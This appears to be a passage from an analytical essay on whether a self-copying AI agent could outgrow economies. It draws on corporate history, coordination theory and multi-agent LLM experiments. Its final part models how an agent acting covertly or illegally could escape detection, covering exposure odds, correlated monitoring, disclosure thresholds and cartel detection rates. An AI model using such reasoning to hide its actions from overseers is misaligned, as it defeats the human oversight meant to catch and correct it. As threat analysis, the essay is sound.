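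New rivals and new products then reduced Standard's share. Crude output roughly tripled between 1876 and 1882, mainly because of a field at Bradford, Pennsylvania. Standard couldn't build pipelines and storage quickly enough to handle it all, which left oil for independent refiners. After producers found oil on the Gulf Coast around 1900, Standard bought only about 10% of the region's output. New companies such as Gulf Oil and the Texas Company, later Texaco, used the rest to enter the industry, mainly as sellers of fuel oil. Standard's share of fuel oil sales fell from about 85% in 1899 to 31% in 1906–11.

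Standard still sold about 75% of the country's kerosene, but kerosene mattered less because electric light was replacing lamps and cars needed gasoline. Kerosene and other lamp oils fell from 86% of the value of refined products in 1879 to 27% in 1914. A monopoly can therefore become less important without losing its original customers to a direct competitor.

In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered Standard to split into 34 companies. The Cato Institute argues that new competitors had already weakened the monopoly, and the table supports this, although a widely quoted figure of 91% for Standard's share of production in 1904 makes the timing less certain. But the law was already influencing Standard's choices before the breakup, so the earlier decline wasn't purely a market outcome. Williamson and colleagues list three common explanations for Standard's absence from the Gulf Coast: the crude yielded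 little kerosene, executives expected better investments elsewhere, and Texas had brought an antitrust case against Standard's main marketing affiliate in the state. Opponents filed 33 legal complaints against Standard between 1880 and 1911.

The court's break-up of Standard Oil ended the company's control of the industry without taking away the money it had made. The new companies initially had the same owners as the old one, and Rockefeller's fortune rose from about $300 million in 1911 to more than $900 million by the end of 1913.

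### Google's monopoly and the courts

Google handled about 90% of American search queries for years, according to the Department of Justice, which sued it in October 2020. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, grants that Google first won its users with a better search engine. Later it paid phone makers and others to make it the default search engine, including an estimated $20 billion to Apple in 2022. The Department of Justice describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which monopoly profits paid for the deals that protected the monopoly. Smaller rivals couldn't afford to match those payments, so Google's size gave it another kind of increasing return. But the payments could only protect Google's share of searches, because there was little left to gain.

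To keep growing quickly, Google had to enter other markets. It did this partly through more than 260 acquisitions between 2001 and 2020, including YouTube, the phone software Android, and DoubleClick, whose tools websites use to sell advertising space.

Entering a market without buying the leader can be much harder. In 2011 Google launched a social network, Google+, to compete with Facebook and linked it to many of its other products. Google closed the consumer version in 2019. Companies in many businesses may lose focus and run each one less well. Google+ could be an example, but Facebook's users also had little reason to join a network that their friends weren't using. Network effects can protect a leading company in its own market and also keep it out of markets that other companies lead.

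Courts have now ruled twice that Google broke antitrust law, but neither judge broke it up. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the search case, declined to force Google to sell its Chrome browser. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was then worth $2.6 trillion (Fortune, 2025). Mehta banned exclusive distribution deals, ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, and set up a committee to monitor it for six years (Michigan Public, 2025). The data-sharing order targets one source of increasing returns, but Google may still pay to be the default search engine.

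Generative AI, a possible substitute for conventional search, also played a key role in the ruling, according to DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025). Vaheesan, whose institute filed briefs supporting the government, thinks Mehta gave this threat to Google too much weight.

In the second case, about advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema also rejected a break-up. Her opinion, released in September 2026, requires Google's advertising tools to work with competing ones and limits Google's ability to favour its own (Department of Justice, 2026). US enforcers have now lost all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

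Neither case is over. In the search appeal, the government wants the court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. Google is also appealing in the advertising case.

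So far, courts have restricted how Google competes without making it smaller, and they took almost five years to impose the first remedies in the search lawsuit. In that time, an agent that grew by 50% a year would become more than seven times as large.

### What company statistics imply about the exponent

Standard Oil and Google are unusual, so we can't learn much from them about how growth normally changes with size. In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a company's expected growth rate doesn't depend on its size. Gibrat's law corresponds to an *a* of 1. Under this law, luck produces some very large companies even if no company is better than any other, because a few have many good years in a row. But the average company grows only as fast as the rest.

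The law is only approximately true. Small companies tend to grow faster than large ones, which suggests an *a* below 1. Part of that difference is an illusion, because small companies that do badly often close and drop out of the data. America's largest employers also grew much faster when they were small, but they wouldn't have become the largest otherwise.

Another exception is that growth rates vary less among large companies than among small ones (Amaral 2001). Earlier estimates imply that if one company is a thousand times larger than another, its yearly growth rate fluctuates about a third as much. This doesn't change *a*, but it means size gives some protection against shocks.

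An *a* slightly below 1 is hard to distinguish from 1. If *a* were 0.95, a company that had grown a thousandfold would still be growing at 71% of its original rate, and normal year-to-year variation could easily hide the difference. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of about 0.85 for public companies implies a sharper fall, to 35%.

The distribution of company sizes gives indirect evidence. *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes* (Axtell, 2001) used data on all tax-paying American companies and found that the chance of a company being larger than some size is inversely proportional to that size. Companies with at least 10,000 employees are therefore about a tenth as common as those with at least 1,000. This pattern, called a Zipf distribution, fits an *a* close to 1. If *a* were well below 1 and all companies had the same *c*, their sizes would bunch together. If *a* were well above 1, the leader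 would pull far ahead.

This pattern doesn't prove that *a* is 1, because different kinds of growth can produce the same distribution. *Firm Sizes* (Axtell, 2006) found that a standard model of random growth produces fluctuations quite unlike those of real companies. The pattern also seems to weaken at the top. If the sizes of America's roughly six million employers followed an exact Zipf distribution, the largest would employ about 6% of all workers. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 1.6 million American workers, or a little over 1% of private employment. We would expect this shortfall if growth slowed for the largest companies, but one company is weak evidence.

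A company also has to survive to keep compounding. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. A company's chance of disappearing in a given year was about the same whatever its age, and about half were gone after ten years. At that rate, one in eight would last thirty years.

This result is about age, but it also gives indirect evidence on whether large companies disappear less often. Older companies tend to be larger, so if size gave strong protection, older companies should disappear less often, and they don't. Many of the companies that disappeared had been bought by others, though, which needn't mean that their owners lost money. If disappearing did mean losing everything, a company would have to grow by about 10% a year while it survived to outgrow, on average, a world economy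 growing by 3%, once the chance of disappearing is included.

Surviving companies usually reach a point where their share of the economy stops rising. A chart by Hamilton and Daepp, reproduced in Connected in Cairo's *Corporate Mortality and the Culture of Failure* (2015), shows the sales of about 30,000 companies, adjusted for inflation and the growth of the economy. These adjusted sales tend to level off as companies mature, which means that the companies are then growing only as fast as the economy.

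### Why no company has taken over an economy

Amazon had the highest revenue of any company in 2025, at about $717 billion, equal to about 0.6% of the world's output of around $117 trillion. Its actual share of output was smaller, because revenue includes the cost of goods Amazon buys from suppliers. Economists measure output by value added, which excludes those purchases.

Comparing a company's market value with a country's annual output makes the company look far larger than comparing its revenue does. Alphabet's market value in September 2025 was $2.6 trillion, about what Italy produces in a year. But market value is the price of owning the company and all its future profits, while a country's output is only what it produces in a year. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about $400 billion, less than a sixth of Italy's output. Market value is more comparable to household wealth, and Italian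 households own more than $12 trillion, several times what Alphabet was worth.

Companies stay this small mostly because demand is limited and new markets are expensive to enter. People spend only a small part of their income on any one product, so even a complete monopoly of lamp oil or search is a small part of an economy. To get much larger, a company has to win many markets, often against established rivals with increasing returns of their own. Standard Oil faced no federal antitrust law until 1890, yet it never accounted for much more than 1% of the American economy. Google has kept its search monopoly for more than a decade, and no court has made it sell a business, but Alphabet's revenue is only about 0.3% of world output. Management costs also rise as an organisation grows.

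Law matters more because it blocks shortcuts to growth. Standard Oil went from 10% of its industry to 90% in eight years largely by taking over its rivals, which regulators would probably block today. Laws against theft and violence matter even more, because they stop a company from seizing what it can't win from customers.

The nearest exception is the East India Company, which was allowed to use force. England's queen chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. It built its own army, defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. It spent the taxes on soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By 1803 it had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. It later controlled most of India, which probably accounted for around a sixth of world output.

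The East India Company could grow this large because it had become a government and could tax everything its subjects produced. With only a monopoly on tea, it could have sold no more than people wanted to drink.

Conquest had rising costs too. The East India Company nearly ran out of money in 1772, after a famine in Bengal and years of heavy military spending, and had to borrow £1.4 million from the British government. In return, Parliament began to supervise it. In 1805, the Company's directors recalled Lord Wellesley, the governor-general who had greatly expanded its territory, partly because his wars had left it deep in debt.

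These costs slowed the Company, but it was Parliament that removed it from power, in stages. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. After a large rebellion in 1857, the British Crown took over its territory and army. The Company had outgrown every rival in India, but it still depended for its charter on a government that could take everything away.

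## Do copies of an AI escape the costs of coordination?

An AI that can copy itself might avoid most of the coordination overhead that companies face. A letter from the East India Company's directors in London could take six months to reach Bengal, so governors there often acted before consulting the directors and explained their decisions later. Modern companies communicate faster, but their managers still spend much of their time telling one another what is happening and what to do. If this overhead rises with size, it limits a company's growth even when there are more customers to win and no risk of an antitrust case.

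### Why one firm doesn't produce everything

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why companies exist when people could buy everything they need from one another, and why one big firm doesn't produce everything. His answer to the first question was that using markets has costs. A buyer has to discover prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase, whereas an employer hires someone once and then gives orders.

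But giving orders has costs too, and Coase expected them to rise with each activity a firm takes on, as the person in charge makes more mistakes and puts people and equipment to worse use. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the work to another firm. Coase thought these costs would rise faster if a firm's activities were far apart or unlike one another, or if prices changed often.

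In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, explained one reason coordination gets harder as a team grows. If everyone on a team of *n* people has to coordinate with everyone else, the team has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels of communication, so five people have 10 channels and fifty have 1,225.

Suppose each person works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it coordinating with each colleague. A team of 10 has 355 hours left for useful work, a team of 40 has 820, a team of 60 has only 630, and a team of 81 has none. The trader whose costs grew with the square of capital faced the same kind of hard cap.

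Organisations avoid this problem by limiting who talks to whom. If one of the fifty people coordinates the rest, they need 49 channels instead of 1,225. But one person can supervise only so many others, so a large organisation also needs supervisors of supervisors.

### What each layer of management loses

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had eighteen people copy a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous person's version, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that orders and reports get distorted in the same way as they pass through layers of management. In his model, subordinates carry out only a fraction of what their superiors intend, and the losses compound with each layer. If that fraction is 90%, six layers leave 53% of the effort on target, compared with 94% if the fraction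 is 99%.

The table assumes that each manager supervises ten people. It counts useful work in units of one worker whose whole effort is on target.

| Layers below the top | Workers in the lowest layer | Useful work at 90% | Useful work at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 81 | 98 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 729 | 970 |
| 6 | 1 million | 531,000 | 941,000 |
| 9 | 1 billion | 387 million | 914 million |

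Even if each layer passes on only 90% of the intended effort, adding a layer multiplies the workforce by ten and useful work by nine, so total output keeps growing. If the organisation spent all its output on hiring more workers, it would follow the growth equation with an *a* of about 0.95, which would barely restrain an agent. For *a* to fall to the 0.85 or so that Zhang and colleagues estimated for American companies, each layer would have to pass on only 71% of the intended effort. For it to fall to 0.5, the share would have to be about 32%.

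Overhead can stop growth if workers cost nearly as much as they produce. Suppose each worker costs $80,000 a year and would produce $100,000 if fully on target, but each layer of management preserves only 90% of that output. Leaving aside managers' pay, a firm with two layers earns $1,000 per worker, and a firm with three loses $7,100 per worker. If each layer preserved 99%, the firm wouldn't lose money until its 23rd layer, when it would have 10^23 workers at ten subordinates per manager. A modest improvement in communication could therefore remove the limit on a firm's size for all practical purposes.

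*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson as saying that control weakens even if subordinates have exactly the same objectives as their superiors. Messages still get garbled, and a chief executive who takes on more divisions has less time to learn about each one. An AI whose copies all had the same goals would avoid disobedience, but it could still face both of these problems.

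Economists have disputed the model. According to van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that an organisation with good monitoring could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that the number of layers of management doesn't limit an organisation's size if workers can't tell when they are being checked. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both arguments, but Calvo and Wellisz's condition would be easy to meet with software, since an AI could inspect a copy's work at any moment without warning.

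They also claim that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, which is a stronger claim than Williamson's. In their simulation, a boss and a subordinate exchange slightly garbled orders and reports, and the boss uses each report to decide what to ask next. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs of 100 rounds, and in the other two when they were run for longer. But the simulation assumed that distortion worsens more than proportionally as information gets poorer. An earlier version without that assumption produced fluctuations but no collapse, so the simulation is weak evidence that collapse is inevitable, even in human organisations.

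### The case for copies

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a group of identical programs with a common goal would avoid many of the inefficiencies of human groups, whose members never fully agree on what they want. In the essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines what a company could do with such a group. Google's chief executive can't personally oversee the company's roughly 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 of its middle managers and review every product and piece of code. A central version would send out specialised copies and later absorb what they had learned. The copies could exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting everything into words, which Patel thinks would almost eliminate miscommunication.

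In Williamson's terms, the fraction of effort that survives each layer of management would approach 100%. In Coase's terms, the cost of organising another transaction would hardly rise, so firms would grow larger. A successful company could also reproduce itself. Patel points out that an investor could make a hundred copies of an AI and put each in charge of a different industry, which is impossible with a gifted human founder.

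Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, reach a similar conclusion from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can never gather all the knowledge scattered among the people they direct. A café manager, for example, may know what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If she can't pass that knowledge on, it is more efficient for her to own the ovens than for a distant head office to do so, because ownership gives her more reason to keep learning. AI can turn much of this knowledge into data that the head office can copy, and can process far more of it than a human executive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find the early evidence largely consistent with this, but the research they draw on mostly concerns older information technology.

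Patel says he is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work. He also doubts that one firm would necessarily take over the whole economy, because firms need profits and losses as an outside test of their internal plans. A company that bought and sold almost everything internally would have fewer market prices to use in detecting waste.

Copying also spreads mistakes. In *stochastic collywobbles*, the writer Dan Davies argues that language models would reproduce human managers' errors, because they learn from the record of human decisions and nobody has a reliable collection of good and bad decisions. The objection is weaker if AI managers learn from the results of their own decisions, as Patel expects. Even then, the copies running Patel's company would all start with the same blind spots, whereas those of 30,000 human managers differ.

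### Copies that learn different things

Copies of an AI stop being identical once they start work. In John Wentworth's LessWrong story about an AI that needs at least 15 years to conquer the world, the AI says it can't reliably coordinate even with its own copies. Copies that learn different things come to understand the world differently, so they can interpret the same instruction differently. The AI could prevent its copies from changing how they see the world, but that would severely limit what they could learn. It could also synchronise them regularly, but that would require an enormous amount of data.

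Suppose 1,000 copies each learn one useful thing an hour. Sharing every lesson with every other copy takes 999,000 transfers an hour, and a million copies would need about a trillion. Computers can send data easily, but each copy would also have to absorb about a million lessons an hour, and it would run short of time, as Williamson's overstretched chief executive does.

Patel's proposal avoids much of this coordination work. A central model would absorb all the lessons once, and new copies of it would then replace the old ones, so the work would grow in proportion to the number of copies instead of its square. He compares this to Tesla's driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers. Between updates, though, the copies would still diverge. If the central model summarised their experience to save time, it would lose some detail. The amount of coordination needed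 therefore depends on how quickly the copies diverge and how much each copy needs to know of what the others learn.

Wentworth introduces the story as a scenario he is exploring but doesn't think is true. In the comments he says he doesn't expect differences in understanding to be much of a problem, but thinks they could be, because researchers understand them so poorly. They would hold back even an AI only if the shared background needed to delegate a task grew very quickly with the task's complexity, and if splitting complex tasks into simple ones took too much work to be practical. Experiments with today's language models give some evidence on how much work that splitting takes.

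### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested four types of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In the third, all the agents talked to one another, and the fourth had a coordinator as well as some direct conversation between agents. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement (single agent or type of team), and allowed teams and single agents the same total number of steps.

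| Task | Worst team against a single agent | Best team against a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line computer tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to split into separate tasks. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads regulatory filings and a third studies the effect on operations, and a coordinator combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, steps depend on earlier ones. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see it.

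Averaged over the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the average is a poor guide to any particular task. Coordination overhead ranged from 58% for agents working separately to 515% for teams that combined a coordinator with direct conversation. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

These results are better evidence about how to use a fixed amount of computing power than about what happens when an agent acquires more. Each team had to divide its computing power between conversation and work, whereas a growing agent could give each new copy computing power of its own. The models are also more than a year old, and no team had more than four agents.

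More computing power doesn't remove the delay that comes from dependent steps. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the most that *s* workers can speed up a job if a share *p* of it can run in parallel:

`speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)`

| Share that can run in parallel | 5 workers | 100 workers | 1 million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
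| 90% | 3.6 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 4.8 times | 50 times | 100 times |

The formula assumes that communication is free and perfect, so it would apply even to copies that could read one another's minds. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested it with teams of up to five copies of the same model, each team completing twenty small programming tasks. In some versions eighteen of the tasks were independent, and in others sixteen depended on one another. When the researchers assigned the work in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as one agent. When the agents divided it up themselves, the median team was only 0.88 times as fast as one agent.

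The self-organised teams often edited the same file at once, overwrote one another's work or started on a task before its prerequisites existed. They failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned work. The agents were copies with the same goal and could message each other, so a shared goal alone didn't prevent these coordination problems.

But dividing the work well prevented much of it. When their work was assigned, teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't fall significantly short of Amdahl's limit on the most divisible tasks, though teams of the other two models did. On the most interdependent tasks, teams with assigned work used almost six times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as a single agent but finished only 1.13 times as fast.

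Amdahl's law limits how quickly an agent can finish one job, but not how many jobs it can do at once. This favours ways of making money that an agent can repeat in parallel. Ten thousand copies could each run a separate shop with little need to communicate, although each shop can sell only so much. But if a chip design has to go through one round of testing before the next can begin, extra copies can't start the second round early.

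### Larger teams in 2026

Several studies since then have tried larger teams, with results that at first seem contradictory. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rises with the number of agents, peaks and then falls, while token use grows with the square of the number, as one would expect from Brooks's count of channels. Logical reasoning declined most. The accuracy of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, fell by about 27% between one agent and eight. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested teams that had a memory of earlier tasks. Larger teams usually did better, but with one model a team of three beat a team of five.

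*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) found no such decline in much larger teams. Going from 8 agents to 64 raised costs by only 12% and barely changed the quality of the work. In another series, quality was 0.964 out of 1 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, a difference easily explained by chance. This shows that adding agents need not make a team work worse, but it is poor evidence that adding them helps. About 45% of the 256 agents took no part, and the scores were already so close to the maximum that extra agents could do little to improve them.

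In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications. Token use per agent was lowest at about six to eight agents. This is not necessarily the best team size, because the measure doesn't account for software quality, and agents in a larger team may use fewer tokens simply because each has less to do. Beyond eight agents, token use per agent rose, so total token use grew faster than the team. Wu and colleagues then tried Brooks's remedy, a "surgical team" of specialists under one coordinator. It matched other arrangements on quality and token use but took longer.

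In shared software, coordination overhead depends heavily on whether agents' changes fit together. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested agents working in parallel without knowing about one another. The combined code worked 51% to 54% of the time when their changes complemented each other, depending on the merging method, but only 10% to 16% of the time when the changes contradicted each other. More sophisticated merging recovered little of the difference. Among models with publicly available weights, the best parallel arrangement succeeded on 28% of the contradictory changes, compared with 60% when one agent finished its work and then handed over to another.

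Better planning can prevent many of these collisions. In *Before the Pull Request* (2026), when agents couldn't see what the others were doing, 78% of the work they completed repeated a teammate's task. A shared record of who was doing what reduced this to zero and more than tripled the number of different tasks finished per round. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), up to 32 agents rewrote the same file at once. Without planning, every agent after the first caused a conflict, and a system that warned agents about conflicts was always too late to help. A planner that scheduled the work in advance prevented every conflict. Both papers tested their own tools, the second on scripted examples, so messier projects might benefit less. Avoiding conflicts also may not save time if agents have to wait their turn.

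A team can still produce far more than its members could alone in the same time. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes how sixteen copies of Anthropic's Claude wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. It could compile the Linux operating system. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the code fell short of expert quality, and a single dependency can block all sixteen agents. Carlini did not compare the team with a smaller one, so his experiment shows that sixteen agents can complete a large project but not how much the sixteenth added.

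### Thirty copies, one opinion

Copies are also less useful when an agent wants a second opinion. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how many independent answers a team of *N* agents is really worth:

`effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)`

Here *ρ* measures how strongly the agents' answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. If *ρ* stays at 0.5, thirty agents are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more agents never raises that number above two. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, copies of one small model had a *ρ* of about 0.97 before exchanging any messages, so thirty copies provided hardly more variety than one.

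Discussion made the copies' answers more alike. On difficult arithmetic problems, thirty copies that reconsidered their answers alone were equivalent to about six independent ones, but thirty that debated were equivalent to only 1.8. Less variety isn't always a loss, because agents that are all correct also agree. Most of the models were small, and the measure matters less when copies divide up a job than when they all answer the same question. Still, the result suggests that an AI checking an important decision with a thousand copies of itself might learn little more than from asking a few.

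Of the remedies that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different models raised the ceiling. Mixing models brings back some of the problem in Wentworth's story, because different models are less likely than copies of one model to understand an instruction in the same way.

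## Does growth make an agent easier to notice and stop?

An agent that runs thousands of copies can do thousands of things at once, and each of them gives someone a chance to notice. This matters most to an agent that breaks the law or needs to hide what it is doing, because its detection risk adds up. If every covert act has the same independent chance *p* of exposure, the chance that *n* acts all go unnoticed is

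`(1 − p)^n`

When *p* is 1%, the chance that every act goes unnoticed is 37% for 100 acts and less than 1% for 500. Greater care helps only in proportion to how much it lowers *p*. An agent that reduced *p* to 0.1% could carry out 1,000 acts at the same overall risk as 100 acts at 1%.

### When the risk isn't constant

The formula limits an agent less if each act can be bigger than the last. An agent that doubled its wealth with every act would need only 29 acts to turn $1 million into more than the world's $400 trillion of physical capital. If each act had a 1% chance of being noticed, the agent would have a 75% chance of completing all 29 unnoticed. But the chance of being noticed must rise with size at some point, because the last act would take $268 trillion, which nobody could miss. The outcome depends on how fast that chance rises. The table follows the first ten doublings, from $1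 million to about $1 billion.

| How the chance of exposure changes | First act | Tenth act | Chance that all ten go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| Rises with the square root of the amount taken | 1% | 23% | 45% |
| Rises in proportion to the amount taken | 1% | 100% (from the eighth act on) | 0% |

Exposures are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the people watching cannot see anything the agent does, and a 10% chance that they can, in which case they catch each act 10% of the time. The average chance of exposure per act is still 1%, but the chance that 100 acts all go unnoticed is about 90%, compared with 37% if exposures were independent. For 500 acts, it is still about 90%. Correlation makes it easier to escape notice, but it also makes discovery more damaging, because an investigator who has found one act knows what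 to look for and can search old records for the rest. If an agent's copies all worked in the same way, one mistake could expose all of them.

Exposure stops an agent only if somebody can and will act on it. Until 1992, Finland allowed cartels, groups of companies that agree to fix prices or divide up customers instead of competing. Companies voluntarily registered more than 900 of them between 1959 and 1993, according to a research summary from the American Economic Association. Cartels spread even though anyone could know about them, and the researchers estimate that by the end of the 1980s more than 90% of Finnish manufacturing firms belonged to one.

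### Rules that make size visible

Several kinds of rules reveal large holdings or cap them. These are some of the main American thresholds as they stood in 2025:

| What the rule covers | Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes in listed companies | More than 5% of a class of voting shares | The owner files a public report, usually within five business days if it wants to influence the company |
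| Investment managers' holdings | $100 million of listed American shares | The manager publishes its holdings every quarter |
| Large traders | $20 million or 2 million shares in a day | The trader registers with the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Natural gas futures | 2,000 contracts in the last few days of trading | The trader may not hold more without an exemption |
| Cash at a bank | More than $10,000 in a day | The bank reports it to the Treasury |
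| Suspicious transactions | $5,000, if the bank suspects a crime | The bank reports it to the Treasury |

These sums are tiny compared with what an agent would need to dominate the world. A manager with $100 million holds one four-millionth of $400 trillion, so an agent that invested lawfully in American shares would appear in public records very early in its growth. But those records help stop an agent only if someone acts on them, and American financial institutions file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year.

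The rules also reveal holdings much better than intentions. An investor who holds more than 5% of a company's shares and wants to influence it must state its purpose, but a purpose is harder to check than a number of shares. Disclosed holdings can also be incomplete. Public filings didn't show the $160 billion of positions that Archegos built up before it collapsed, and each of its banks could see only its own part.

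A position limit goes further than disclosure because it stops a trader from growing in that market. But its scope can be narrow. The natural gas limit in the table applies only shortly before delivery, so it wouldn't have capped Amaranth's January contracts in July 2006.

Disclosure can also make a large position less attractive. India requires foreign funds with holdings above a size threshold to reveal their ultimate owners. According to Business Standard, two funds that had challenged the rule sold holdings above the threshold in 2024 and withdrew their case.

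### How often authorities catch cartels

Illegal cartels give some idea of how long a profitable secret can last. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that American authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us …?*, list two later estimates made with similar methods, and *Probability of cartel detection* (2026) adds one for Peru.

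| Place and period | Cases | Estimated chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1961–88 | 184 convictions | 13–17% |
| European Union, 1969–2007 | 86 convictions | about 13% |
| More than 20 developing countries, 1995–2013 | more than 200 cartels | 24% |
| Peru, since 1992 | the competition authority's cartel decisions | 18–31% |

A cartel with a 15% chance of ending each year would have a 20% chance of lasting ten years and a 4% chance of lasting twenty. If the yearly chance were 25%, its chance of lasting ten years would be 6%.

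Harrington and Wei show that many economists have misread these figures. A cartel can end because the authorities catch it or because its members fall out. Data on how long known cartels lasted can give the combined chance of the two, but not the chance of each. The estimates are therefore upper limits on the chance of being caught. Bryant and Eckard acknowledged this by writing "at most", but many later papers treat 15% as the chance itself.

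Suppose that 15% of cartels end each year. If the authorities catch all of that 15%, they eventually catch every cartel. If they catch only 1% a year and the other 14% collapse on their own, 93% of cartels are never caught. The known cartels would have lasted equally long in both cases, so we can't infer from their lifespans how many were never caught.

Undiscovered cartels may also differ from the known ones. The data include too many cartels that are easy to catch, which makes the average cartel look shorter-lived than it is. They also include too few that collapse quickly, because the authorities have less time to find them, and this makes the average look longer-lived. Harrington and Wei conclude that the overall bias is modest, and estimate a 17% chance each year that a cartel collapses or is discovered.

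A different method comes from biologists, who tag some of the fish in a lake, release them and later catch a second sample. If one fish in ten in the second sample has a tag, the biologists probably tagged about a tenth of the lake's fish. *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2013) applied the method to companies and found evidence that authorities discover fewer than a fifth of the companies that join cartels. The method still depends on assumptions about undetected companies, and it can't count any that had no chance of being caught.

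The threat of detection can deter more companies than are caught. Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi, in *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, estimate that enforcement prevents about two thirds of the harm cartels would otherwise do. Their cautious estimate is at least half, which is seven times the harm that authorities detect. These figures are rough because they rely on the behaviour of legal cartels to estimate what would happen without enforcement. An AI can't go to prison, but it would have a similar reason for restraint if it expected to lose its money or computers once exposed.

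None of these estimates shows how quickly the risk rises as a cartel grows. Harrington and Wei suggest that a cartel with more members may be easier to discover because more people might reveal it. The same would apply to an agent that needed many human helpers.

### Jane Street's profits in India

In 2024 Jane Street sued two former employees and a rival, the hedge fund firm Millennium Management, alleging that they had taken a secret trading strategy. Its lawyer told the court that the strategy had earned $1 billion in 2023, but didn't name the market. The other side's lawyers accidentally revealed that it was India, according to Sethuraman in *Explained*. Jane Street also said that its profits from the strategy had halved in March 2024 because a competitor was using it too. That drop is close to what Kyle's model would predict when a second insider arrives.

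Press reports of the lawsuit led the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, to begin examining the trades in April 2024. In February 2025, an exchange wrote to Jane Street to warn it against large positions and certain trading patterns. SEBI said the firm was still running very large positions in May. National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the order SEBI issued on 3 July 2025.

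The case concerns options on an index of bank shares. Their value depends on the level of the index, and traders can use them to bet large amounts with little money. SEBI alleged that on days the options expired, Jane Street aggressively bought bank shares and futures to push the index up, then sold them while holding much larger options bets that would pay out when the index fell.

Moving prices normally costs a large trader money, but SEBI alleges that Jane Street did it deliberately in a small market to profit in a much bigger one. On one of the days SEBI examined, trading in the index options was equivalent to 353 times the trading in the underlying shares. Between January 2023 and March 2025, Jane Street made about 433 billion rupees on index options in India and lost about 77 billion on shares, share futures and index futures.

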